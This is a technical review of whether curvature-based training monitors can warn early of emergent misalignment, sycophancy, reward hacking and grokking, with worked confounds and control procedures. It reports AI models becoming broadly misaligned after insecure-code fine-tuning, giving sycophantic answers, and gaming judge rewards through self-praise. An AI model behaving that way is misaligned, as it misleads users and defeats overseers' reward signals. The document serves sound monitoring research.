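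Initialization can change sharpness with little effect on performance. Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Three of them (PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA) initialize both LoRA matrices from a decomposition of the pretrained weights or of the gradient. These three had much larger top Hessian eigenvalues than plain LoRA and needed lower learning rates, about ten times lower for PiSSA. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, the best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of each other.

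### Adam's changing scales

Preconditioned sharpness can rise while the Hessian stays the same, because Adam's scales change during training. Each scale is the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If the previous average has a weight of 0.95 in each update and a parameter receives no gradient for 100 steps, its scale shrinks to about 8% of its earlier value, and the preconditioned curvature along that parameter becomes 13 times as large.

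Meterez and colleagues froze Adam's scales in their stability tests. Rarely active neurons, which may also explain the large negative eigenvalues they found, disrupted these tests. When such a neuron became active again or a rare token reappeared, its gradient caused a very large step. Nearly every setting diverged until the researchers removed the most extreme 1% of sequences.

The danger is greater when the monitor measures a held-out loss. For example, fine-tuning on code may rarely activate a neuron that matters for medical questions. Adam's scale for that neuron's weights would then be tiny, which would inflate the curvature of a loss on medical questions.

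Scales are also unreliable at the start of a run. When Kalra and colleagues reconstructed Adam's state for OLMo-2, the scales settled within 100 steps. In a run as short as Schreiber and Goldstein's, which lasted 43 steps, the scales could still be settling when training ends.

### Training choices also change misalignment

Learning rate affects behaviour as well as curvature. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at the default learning rate and again at 0.03 times that rate. They compared each model's alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with that of a model trained on secure code. The lower rate reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points, or by 76.5%, and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate and couldn't get intermediate checkpoints through OpenAI's interface, so the result doesn't show whether the lower rate prevented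 misalignment or only delayed it.

The shape of the schedule seems to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on risky financial advice. They used 29 learning-rate schedules, according to the conference abstract. These were cosine schedules, with and without restarts, and schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment within these pairs was small, and it shrank as they added evaluation questions, as we would expect if it were mostly noise.

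Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. A schedule may therefore affect misalignment mainly by changing how well the model fits the harmful data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima, and they compared schedules on only one model and one dataset. Still, their result means that a curvature monitor has to predict misalignment better than the training loss does.

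The training method matters even when the source of the misalignment is the same. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, first made a teacher model misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful responses of one kind, such as medical advice. They then trained an aligned student from the same original model on harmless prompts in three ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the teacher's responses.
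- In off-policy distillation, it matched the teacher's full probability distribution for each token of those responses.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses itself, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities of the tokens the student had chosen.

For the first two methods, a filter removed visibly misaligned responses. All three methods used the same prompts, batch size and number of steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

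For Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, the share of misaligned but coherent responses was 6.7% before training and averaged 83.3% for the teachers. It reached 57.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 71.5% after off-policy distillation. With mathematics problems as prompts instead of general requests, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation both gave about 25%, so the size of the training method's effect depends on the data.

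The three methods also have different losses, so their curvature would differ even if the students behaved identically. On the same text, supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation have the same Gauss-Newton term but different prediction errors, and therefore different Hessians. In on-policy distillation, the set of responses also changes during training, which affects the curvature too. Higher curvature in the method that produced more misalignment would therefore not be evidence that curvature and misalignment are linked.

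### How a common cause creates a false warning

Suppose two Adam runs last 100 steps and lower the learning rate linearly to zero, the first from 10⁻⁵ and the second from 5 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that preconditioned sharpness stays exactly at the limit, and that the share of misaligned responses is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far and reaches 40% at the end of the first run. These assumptions give the following invented figures.

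| Step | Faster run: sharpness | Faster run: misaligned | Slower run: sharpness | Slower run: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.1 million | 18% | 10.1 million | 9% |
| 50 | 7.6 million | 30% | 15.2 million | 15% |
| 75 | 15.2 million | 38% | 30.4 million | 19% |

Sharpness and misalignment rise together within each run, but the sharper run is less misaligned at every step. At a sharpness of 15.2 million, 38% of responses are misaligned in one run and 15% in the other.

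An alarm set to sound when sharpness doubles from its starting level would sound at step 50 in both runs. If onset is defined as 35% misaligned responses, the faster run reaches it at step 65, so the alarm appears to give 15 steps of notice. The slower run never reaches 35%. The alarm only detects that the learning rate has halved, and a study of the faster run alone would have reported a successful warning.

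### A control procedure

Every run on harmful data needs a control run on benign data with the same schedule, adapter settings and number of steps, like Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code runs. The format of the examples should also match, because *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when harmful data changed from an advice format to a coding format, or the reverse, while its content stayed the same.

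The comparison should measure the difference in curvature between the two runs at the same step, relative to the variation between random seeds. It should also measure the difference at the same training loss, because one dataset may be easier to fit than the other. Both runs need behavioural tests.

One pair of runs should keep the learning rate constant after any warmup. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, gives a simple way to choose that rate. Its standard runs lowered the rate linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over one pass through the data. Its longer runs used a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, the average of the decaying rate, to keep the total size of the updates in the first pass roughly comparable. With β1 = 0.9, the constant rate keeps the stability limit at about 1 million, while the decaying rate raises it from 0.5 million to 5 million by the time 90% of the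 steps are complete.

If misalignment appears under both the constant and decaying learning rates but sharpness rises only under the decaying one, the decay is the likely cause of the rise. If sharpness rises under both, the rise could still be progressive sharpening, so the constant-rate run needs its own benign comparison run. A developer without enough compute for a complete extra run can branch from a checkpoint just before the decay and continue at a constant rate.

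Repeating the fine-tuning at several learning rates helps check whether the training settings trigger the curvature alarm. When steps are small, gradient descent follows nearly the same path at any constant learning rate, and its speed is proportional to the rate. If the alarm and the onset of misaligned behaviour both depend on how far the model has moved along that path, halving the rate should roughly double the number of steps before each occurs. If the alarm stays at the same step, something else probably triggers it, such as the end of the warmup.

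The alarm threshold should be below the lowest stability limit of any run in the comparison. For example, with β1 = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, preconditioned sharpness can't stay far above 3.8 million for long, so a threshold of 5 million might never trigger an alarm, however the model behaves. Runs at some of the lower learning rates may produce no misalignment, which makes them useful for counting false alarms.

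The experiment should use at least two optimizers, and Adam and gradient descent with momentum would be a reasonable pair. Each needs its own learning rate, so the same number of steps will not produce the same amount of learning. Runs should therefore be compared at the same training loss. A lead time that appears only under Adam may still be useful to someone who always trains with Adam, but it would be weak evidence that the loss landscape itself changes before the behaviour does.

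The monitor should measure curvature at each checkpoint twice, once with the optimizer's current scales and once with a fixed preconditioner, a single set of scales saved after warmup. Suppose the raw curvature along one parameter is 2 at both step 100 and step 200, while Adam's scale falls from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by Adam's current scale gives a rise from 20,000 to 40,000, but dividing by a fixed scale of 10⁻⁴ gives 20,000 both times, so the rise comes from Adam's scale. The same fixed scales should be used for the benign partner and the runs with the other optimizer. They also need a minimum value so that rarely active neurons don't dominate the result.

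Judging stability still requires the run's own scales. Dividing the preconditioned sharpness by its current limit shows how close the run is to the edge of stability. If this ratio stays near 1 while sharpness doubles, the learning-rate schedule explains the rise. If the ratio goes from 0.1 to 0.2 at a constant learning rate, stability does not explain the rise, and comparison with the benign partner becomes the main test.

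Testing every combination of two datasets, two optimizers, three learning rates and two schedules with three seeds would take 72 runs. Changing one setting at a time from a standard recipe takes 30, which is practical for adapter runs of 43 steps. For larger runs, a developer could do the full comparison on a smaller model that shows the same behaviour, then repeat only the benign and constant-rate controls at full size.

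## Dating the onset of misaligned behaviour

A curvature alarm is early only if it comes before the misaligned behaviour starts, and the measured onset depends on how the developer tests for the behaviour. To find the first step at which the behaviour passes a threshold and stays past it, a developer has to choose the test questions, a judge to score the answers, the threshold, the spacing of checkpoints and a rule for noisy results. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, which lasted about 40 steps, changing only the questions moves the measured onset by more than 30 steps.

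### The threshold

In the invented run below, the curvature alarm sounds at step 110.

| Training step | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 27% |

If onset is defined as the point where 5% of answers are misaligned, it comes at step 120, 10 steps after the curvature alarm. Raising the threshold to 20% moves onset to step 180 and lengthens the lead time to 70 steps, although the curvature signal is the same. With a 2% threshold, the alarm comes 10 steps after onset.

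A researcher should therefore fix the threshold before looking at the curvature, and also report the lead time at a few other thresholds. Comparing the curvature alarm with a behavioural one removes the dependence on the onset threshold. A behavioural test set to trigger at 5% misaligned answers would do so at step 120, which is 10 steps after the curvature alarm wherever the onset is placed.

Individual answers need a cut-off too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* follows a common convention, in which a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its alignment cut-off from 50 to 90. The share of misaligned answers changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for four models and three tasks. That is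 reassuring about whether fine-tuning caused misalignment, but it doesn't help to date the onset, because any change in the share also changes the step at which it reaches 5%.

Schreiber and Goldstein use a significance test instead of a fixed share. At each checkpoint, they test whether the insecure-code model differs from its secure-code partner with a p-value below 0.05. The onset date then depends on how many answers they collect, and a larger sample would give the same run an earlier onset. If 5% of answers are misaligned in one model and 1% in the other, the difference is not significant with 100 answers from each model, but it is highly significant with 720, the number they used.

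### The questions and the judge

Some questions reveal misalignment much more readily than others. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o scored 32 percentage points lower than its counterpart trained on secure code on "What is your wish?" but only 2 points lower on a question about a user who has had enough of her husband. In the original study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues relied on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein reported a misalignment rate of 20% on those eight and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. With a threshold of 10%, the same model would have an onset on the original eight questions but not on the larger set.

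The 30-step difference occurred in one of the runs that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on insecure code. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model fell behind its secure-code partner around step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the coding task. On the 240 alignment prompts, no lasting difference appeared until after step 36. A change in curvature at step 20 would therefore come about 17 steps too late to warn of the drop on TruthfulQA, but at least 16 steps before the difference on the alignment prompts.

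It is safer to date each behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight behaviours on 3,202 prompts and finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours they show. It excludes prompts on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

Refusals can also shift the date. For hallucination and sycophancy, the benchmark leaves refusals out of the rate because a refusal contains no answer to check. Suppose a model gives 10 false answers to 100 questions, a rate of 10%. If it later refuses half the questions but still gives 10 false answers, the rate rises to 20%. The developer should plot the refusal rate beside the behaviour rate to avoid mistaking a change in refusals for an onset.

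Scores also depend on the judge model. When Schreiber and Goldstein scored 100 completions with two judge models, agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single judge gave the same score on repeated runs 94% of the time. Using one judge for every checkpoint therefore removes most of the noise from judging but none of that judge's bias. Dating the onset again with a judge from another model family shows how much the estimated date depends on the first judge.

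### Noise and checkpoint spacing

Chance will often produce a false onset unless the share of misaligned answers has to stay at or above the threshold after reaching it. Suppose 4% of a model's answers are misaligned throughout a run, the threshold is 5%, and the developer collects 100 answers at each of eight checkpoints. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of reaching the threshold, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. If the share has to stay at or above the threshold until the end of the run, the chance of a false onset falls to 37%, because the last checkpoint can still meet the rule on its own. Requiring at least the last three checkpoints to reach the threshold lowers the chance to 5%.

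Schreiber and Goldstein search backwards from the final checkpoint for the latest one without a significant difference. Every later checkpoint shows a significant difference, so the search works as a persistence rule. It tends to date the onset late, because a single non-significant result near the end of training moves the onset after it, even if many earlier results were significant.

The spacing of checkpoints limits the precision of any lead time. If a study measures both curvature and behaviour every five steps, a recorded lead of five steps could be anything between zero and ten. Schreiber and Goldstein describe saving checkpoints every five steps, although the steps they list for the alignment prompts are all multiples of four. Either spacing is too coarse to confirm a lead of two or three steps.

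Curvature and behaviour must also be measured in the same run, because a different random seed can change the date of onset or prevent it. A run that never passes the threshold has no onset. Deng and colleagues instead date onset in such runs to the final training step, which suits their prediction task but would make a harmless run look like one that became misaligned at that step.

### When emergent misalignment appears

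Schreiber and Goldstein have the broadest evidence on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code, with intermediate checkpoints only for the open models. Seven runs of the open models became significantly misaligned. For each of these runs, the table shows the last checkpoint before that happened and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then, as a share of what it had learned by the end.

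| Model | Seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped each run at its last safe checkpoint would have kept that much of the task performance and avoided measurable misalignment. "Safe" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and the backward search tends to give late dates, so misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier than the dates in the table.

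In DeepSeek-V3.1, task learning was nearly complete by step 8, and misalignment appeared soon afterwards. Learning the task also changes the Hessian, so a curvature change caused by ordinary task learning would come first and could easily be mistaken for a warning of misalignment. The secure-code partner should show a similar change without becoming misaligned, which is why the comparison at equal training loss is important.

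With some training data, misaligned behaviour appears early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the alignment prompts, after learning only 39% of the task on average. No checkpoint combined safe behaviour with 90% of the task performance. But reckless medical advice overlaps with prompts about safety and harm, so part of this early misalignment is probably the trained behaviour itself. Untruthfulness on TruthfulQA, which is further from the training data, appeared late, and in 7 of the 12 models.

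*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), a workshop study, tracked the order of events more finely by testing the model every two steps. Park and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematics data, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. A judge scored hallucination and malicious intent from 0 to 100. In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious intent at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the score for malicious intent was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data.

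The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* puts hallucination about 18 to 22 checkpoints ahead of malicious behaviour, which would be 36 to 44 steps. The two scores first rise only 12 to 14 steps (six to seven checkpoints) apart, so the longer figure must depend on some other marker, such as when the scores peak. Anyone using hallucination as a warning would need to know which marker applies, because it determines whether an alarm at step 20 comes before or after the malicious answers.

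The mathematics runs weaken the case for treating hallucination as a warning, because hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice scores stayed below 0.75. Park and colleagues still date an onset of malice to steps 160 to 186 in these runs, but a threshold of 5 would give no onset. Even in the medical runs, false medical claims are close to what the model is trained to produce, so a rise in hallucination from step 2 may only show that the model is learning its task.

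Measuring a model's internals has not yet given a better date for the onset of misaligned behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible change in a model's representations that consistently predicted when emergent misalignment would begin.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Most language models go through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Preference training methods include RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Three studies from late 2026 find that much of the sycophancy in language models appears before preference training, although researchers have often attributed it to that stage.

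*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage. Its three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how often it validates or avoids challenging someone who asks for advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. For the opinion test, 50% would be neutral.

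| Benchmark and model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning answers: SmolLM3 3B | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Abandoning answers: OLMo 3 7B | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Abandoning answers: Tülu 3 8B | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
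| Advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Advice: OLMo 3 7B | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Advice: Tülu 3 8B | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every case, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. That percentage can understate the effect of preference training because both scores include agreement that was already present after pre-training. For Tülu 3 on opinions, sycophancy rose by 20 points between pre-training and the end of preference training, and 7 of those points came from preference training. The largest late increase, 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

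Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then had the user disagree. To measure yielding, they subtracted how often the model dropped the verdict after a neutral remark. Most of the models already yielded before any supervised fine-tuning or preference training, but the rise came at different points:

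- K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint, with no later trend.
- OLMo-3 7B went from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when its developers added instruction data late in pre-training.
- Apertus 8B stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

Sycophancy in OLMo-3 jumps sharply enough to date, but the training data changed at the same moment. A change of data alters the loss and its Hessian whether or not the model becomes more sycophantic, so a change in curvature at that point would not by itself show that curvature can warn of sycophancy. A better test would measure curvature on the same probe batch before and after the switch, and include a control run that adds different data.

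A model can also become sycophantic about different things while its average rate of yielding stays level. Huang and Cai found that a model's behaviour in pre-training does little to predict which questions it will finally yield on. That pattern forms during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A developer worried about one subject, such as medication, should therefore use questions about that subject to date the onset of sycophancy.

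*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that other studies often combine. All four pretrained models tested already deferred to a wrong claim in the prompt, and did so more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept their own answers when the user merely objected, while every later checkpoint gave them up more often. This second behaviour therefore has an onset after pretraining, and in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, which have a separate checkpoint for supervised fine-tuning, it was present before preference training began.

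Huang and Cai report capitulation in pretrained models, whereas Yao and colleagues find little. The difference may arise because Yao and colleagues let the model choose its own answer to a factual question, while Huang and Cai supplied a verdict that the model might never have held. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 reversed the supplied verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark alone.

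Yao and colleagues also show why a rise in changed answers doesn't always mean more deference. They measure the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer flips to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1.5 but not one with a lead of 2.5. If training makes a model less certain, its leads shrink and flips become more common, even if the user's push is no larger than before.

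### Whether RLHF creates or amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues give the exact condition for RLHF to increase sycophancy. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the reward and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. Sycophancy then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Both the covariance and the average use responses from the starting model. If agreement tends to go with high reward, sycophancy rises, and if correcting the user does, it falls.

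Suppose a model can only agree with the user or correct them, and agreeing earns 1 more unit of reward. RLHF then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^β. A model that starts at 20% agreement reaches 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. One that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7% when β is 2, and one that starts at 0% stays there. In this example RLHF amplifies an existing tendency, and agreement grows smoothly, so nothing distinctive happens at the step where it passes a threshold.

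In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting were common and predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell. This doesn't contradict the mixed results of Yang and colleagues, because the condition allows for change in either direction. At the preference stage, the three models that Yang and colleagues studied were also trained with DPO or, in SmolLM3's case, a relative of it, rather than RLHF with a separate reward model. Preference training may also have had an indirect effect, since other models that had already gone through it generated much of the supervised data.

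The evidence therefore suggests that sycophancy does not usually originate in preference training, though preference training may make it worse. During a preference-training run, a monitor would often have to forecast an increase in sycophancy rather than its onset. If a model already agrees with 50% of false beliefs, it has passed a 5% threshold before the first training step. The developer can instead forecast when agreement will be, for example, 10 percentage points above its starting level.

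Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measures curvature while sycophancy grows. One of the closest, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), compares Hessian eigenvalues in models trained with three preference methods, including DPO. It calculates them only for the parameters of the final layer, which produces the token scores. Comparing trained models also can't show whether curvature changed before behaviour did.

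### Reward hacking and the true reward

The onset of reward hacking should be dated by how much the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward has grown since training began, because the two may use different scales or differ from the start. The true reward should also be plotted separately, because the gap can widen while both rewards are still rising.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created this gap deliberately so that they could measure it. One judge scores each response for quality, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The model trains on the total. Onset is the first step at which the average gap and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature, both smoothed, have passed their thresholds. Wang and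 colleagues repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and report the most common, earliest and latest onset steps.

When the rewarded feature was self-praise in answers to health questions, the most common date was step 460 and the range was 460 to 466. When it was a particular format in an instruction-following task, the most common date was step 301 but the range ran to 443, because the model took about 140 steps to go from using the format in 20% of responses to 30%. A curvature alarm at step 251 of that run would come 50 steps before the most common date and 192 before the latest, so its lead time would depend on which date was used, as in the invented run.

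Visible hacking may also begin later than the learning that leads to it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that models training on exploitable coding tests learned to recognise gaps between the proxy and the true reward before they hacked consistently. A study should therefore state whether it dates the onset of this ability or of the hacking.

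Outside such experiments, developers rarely observe the true reward and must use a substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the majority vote of a panel of judges, at checkpoints 25 training iterations apart. Before training, the weaker of its two training judges agreed with the panel only 76–82% of the time, so training did not cause all of the gap between them. A hack that also fools the panel would leave no gap. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) needs no substitute because its rules are written as code, so a program can determine the true reward of every response.

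If the training record contains no information about correctness beyond the proxy reward, no analysis of that record can date the onset of misaligned behaviour. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two cases with the same automatic checker, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the responses, gradients and parameters have the same distribution in both cases. Any alarm based on them therefore sounds equally often whether or not there are hacks.

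The same must be true of the training objective's curvature, because it is calculated from the same parameters, responses and rewards. A curvature alarm can work only if earlier, labelled runs have shown a difference between hacks and honest answers, and that difference carries over to the new run.

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which check whether accepted responses are actually correct. Audits can also date the onset, but a low threshold requires checking many responses. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, a check of 200 accepted responses measures that share to within about 3 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 1,800 checks at each checkpoint.

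## Checking the method where lead times have been measured

Grokking is a good test for a curvature alarm because test accuracy clearly shows when a network finally generalizes, and the networks are small enough to train dozens of times. Xu measured lead times for the commutator defect in this setting, and the results show that a signal can have a long lead time and still be far from a useful forecast.

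### How the commutator defect works

The commutator defect compares gradient steps on two mini-batches, A and B, taken in opposite orders from the same starting parameters. If the gradients are g_A and g_B, the Hessians are H_A and H_B, and the step size is η, the end points differ by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). The defect is the length of this difference divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps. The step size cancels, which leaves

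D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

Each order needs two gradients, so one measurement takes four forward-backward passes. It needs no second derivatives. Xu takes the median of five measurements every 100 to 500 steps, which adds between 4% and 20% to the gradient computation. Xu raises the alarm when this median is above 20 and more than ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three readings.

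If A and B have the same gradient and Hessian, the order of the steps makes no difference, so the defect D is zero however sharp the loss is.

### Lead times on three tasks

Xu trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In modular arithmetic, the network combines two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply a string of parentheses is nested, after training on only 50 strings.

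| Task | Parameters | Runs in the fit | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 150,000 | 14 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 43 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 11 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The last two columns describe a power law in which lead time is proportional to t^α, where t is the step at which the network groks. R² is the share of the variation the law accounts for. Lead times ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps on Dyck and from 800 to 112,000 on SCAN, and were longest at the lowest learning rates. In modular arithmetic at the standard learning rate, they were between 600 and 1,600 steps. Because α is above 1 on every task, Xu concludes that the lead time is a larger share of the run when training is slower.

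These fits leave out runs in which the alarm failed. One of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked did so at step 2,500 without triggering the alarm. The modular arithmetic experiments in Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* used six learning rates and three seeds. Four operations grokked at every rate, which makes 72 runs if every seed succeeded, but only 43 runs had a detectable rise in the defect. At the highest learning rates, grokking took fewer than 1,000 steps, and any rise came at about the same time as the jump in accuracy.

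The lead time also depends on how Xu dates grokking. For the main Dyck results, Xu requires 98% test accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, which puts one run's grokking at step 2,900 and gives it a lead of 2,700 steps. A later analysis uses the first step with 95% accuracy, which moves the same run's grokking to step 600 and reduces the lead to 400 steps.

### Why the power law fits so well

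A lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so the grokking step appears on both sides of the fit. If the alarm comes early in every run, the two sides are nearly equal whatever triggered it. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in every run, which uses no information about the network, reproduces almost the whole result. Fitting the same law to the same 11 SCAN runs with this alarm in place of the defect gives α = 1.21 and R² = 0.985.

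The law also fails within the range of the data. For SCAN, the fitted lead time is 0.149 × t^1.18, which exceeds t itself once t passes about 39,000 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training.

To forecast grokking, the date of the alarm has to say something about the date of the jump, and among runs with the same settings it says very little. In the three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 10⁻³, the alarm always sounded at step 200, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With readings 100 steps apart, step 200 is also among the three that set the baseline. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok:

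| Dyck run at 10⁻⁴ | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Seed 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Seed 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Settings that the developer already knows explain much of the variation in grokking time. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) trained networks in 384 configurations and used their width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay to predict when they would grok. The formula had an R² of 0.73 without using any measurements taken during training. A fair test of the defect would measure how much adding it improves such a formula.

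*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. Its formula estimates the steps remaining before grokking from the current spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a spectrum is spread out. On average, the error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before grokking. The R² was only 0.54, but estimating the remaining time is harder than the problem Xu's 0.99 describes. The fit used only runs that grokked, so it cannot show how the signal behaves in runs that never grok.

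### Runs that never generalize

Two of the six modular arithmetic operations never grokked. In those runs the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline, which meets the tenfold condition. When the four operations that did grok were trained without weight decay, the defect also accelerated, but the models did not generalize.

The defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline in successful runs, compared with at most 47 times for the two failed operations. A threshold of 100 times the baseline would therefore separate the two groups in hindsight. But the defect would reach that threshold later than the threshold of ten, so the published lead times would not apply. Early in training the two groups overlap, and Xu concludes that growth in the defect does not predict which runs will generalize.

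The later paper on SCAN and Dyck reports no false positives among six control runs, but Xu means that none of the controls grokked. A false positive is a run that triggers the alarm when the event never happens, so the relevant count is the number of controls that triggered the alarm.

Even direct measurements of the Hessian don't give a reliable threshold for predicting grokking. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together and tracked the most negative Hessian eigenvalue. It reached about −63 with a weight decay of 1.0 and about −17 with a weight decay of 0.1, and both groups grokked. Without weight decay it reached about −50, and the networks never generalized. An alarm set at −40 would flag these networks and miss the ones that grokked with a weight decay of 0.1. With a third task added to the same architecture,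 the eigenvalue reached between −10 and −19 at a weight decay of 1.0, so a threshold chosen on two tasks would not carry over to three.

### The gradient in the denominator

The defect has one gradient in its numerator and two in its denominator, so it behaves like curvature divided by gradient size. It can rise when the gradient shrinks, even if the curvature stays the same.

The alarm can sound even when no Hessian entry changes. For example, two batches could have losses x²/2 and (x + y)²/2. Both losses are zero at the origin, so a model could fit both batches perfectly, and both Hessians are constant. At x = y = 1, the defect is 0.5. At x = y = 0.01, both gradients are a hundred times smaller and the defect is 50. This is a hundred times the baseline and well above 20, so it would trigger the alarm.

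This could easily matter in grokking, because the network fits its training data long before it generalizes. But with cross-entropy loss, curvature usually falls along with the gradient. For a single example with loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. Both shrink as p approaches 1, and the ratio of curvature to gradient size is p, which never exceeds 1. In a batch, however, gradients from different examples can cancel while their Gauss-Newton curvatures add up, so the gradient can still shrink faster than the curvature. Without measurements of both, we can't tell how much of the thousandfold rise in some runs comes from this.

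Neither of Xu's two papers on the defect controls for gradient size. A simple control is to multiply D by the square root of ‖g_A‖‖g_B‖, which gives a quantity in the same units as curvature. In the example above, this quantity is 0.84 at both points. The monitor already has the two gradient lengths, so the control takes no extra passes.

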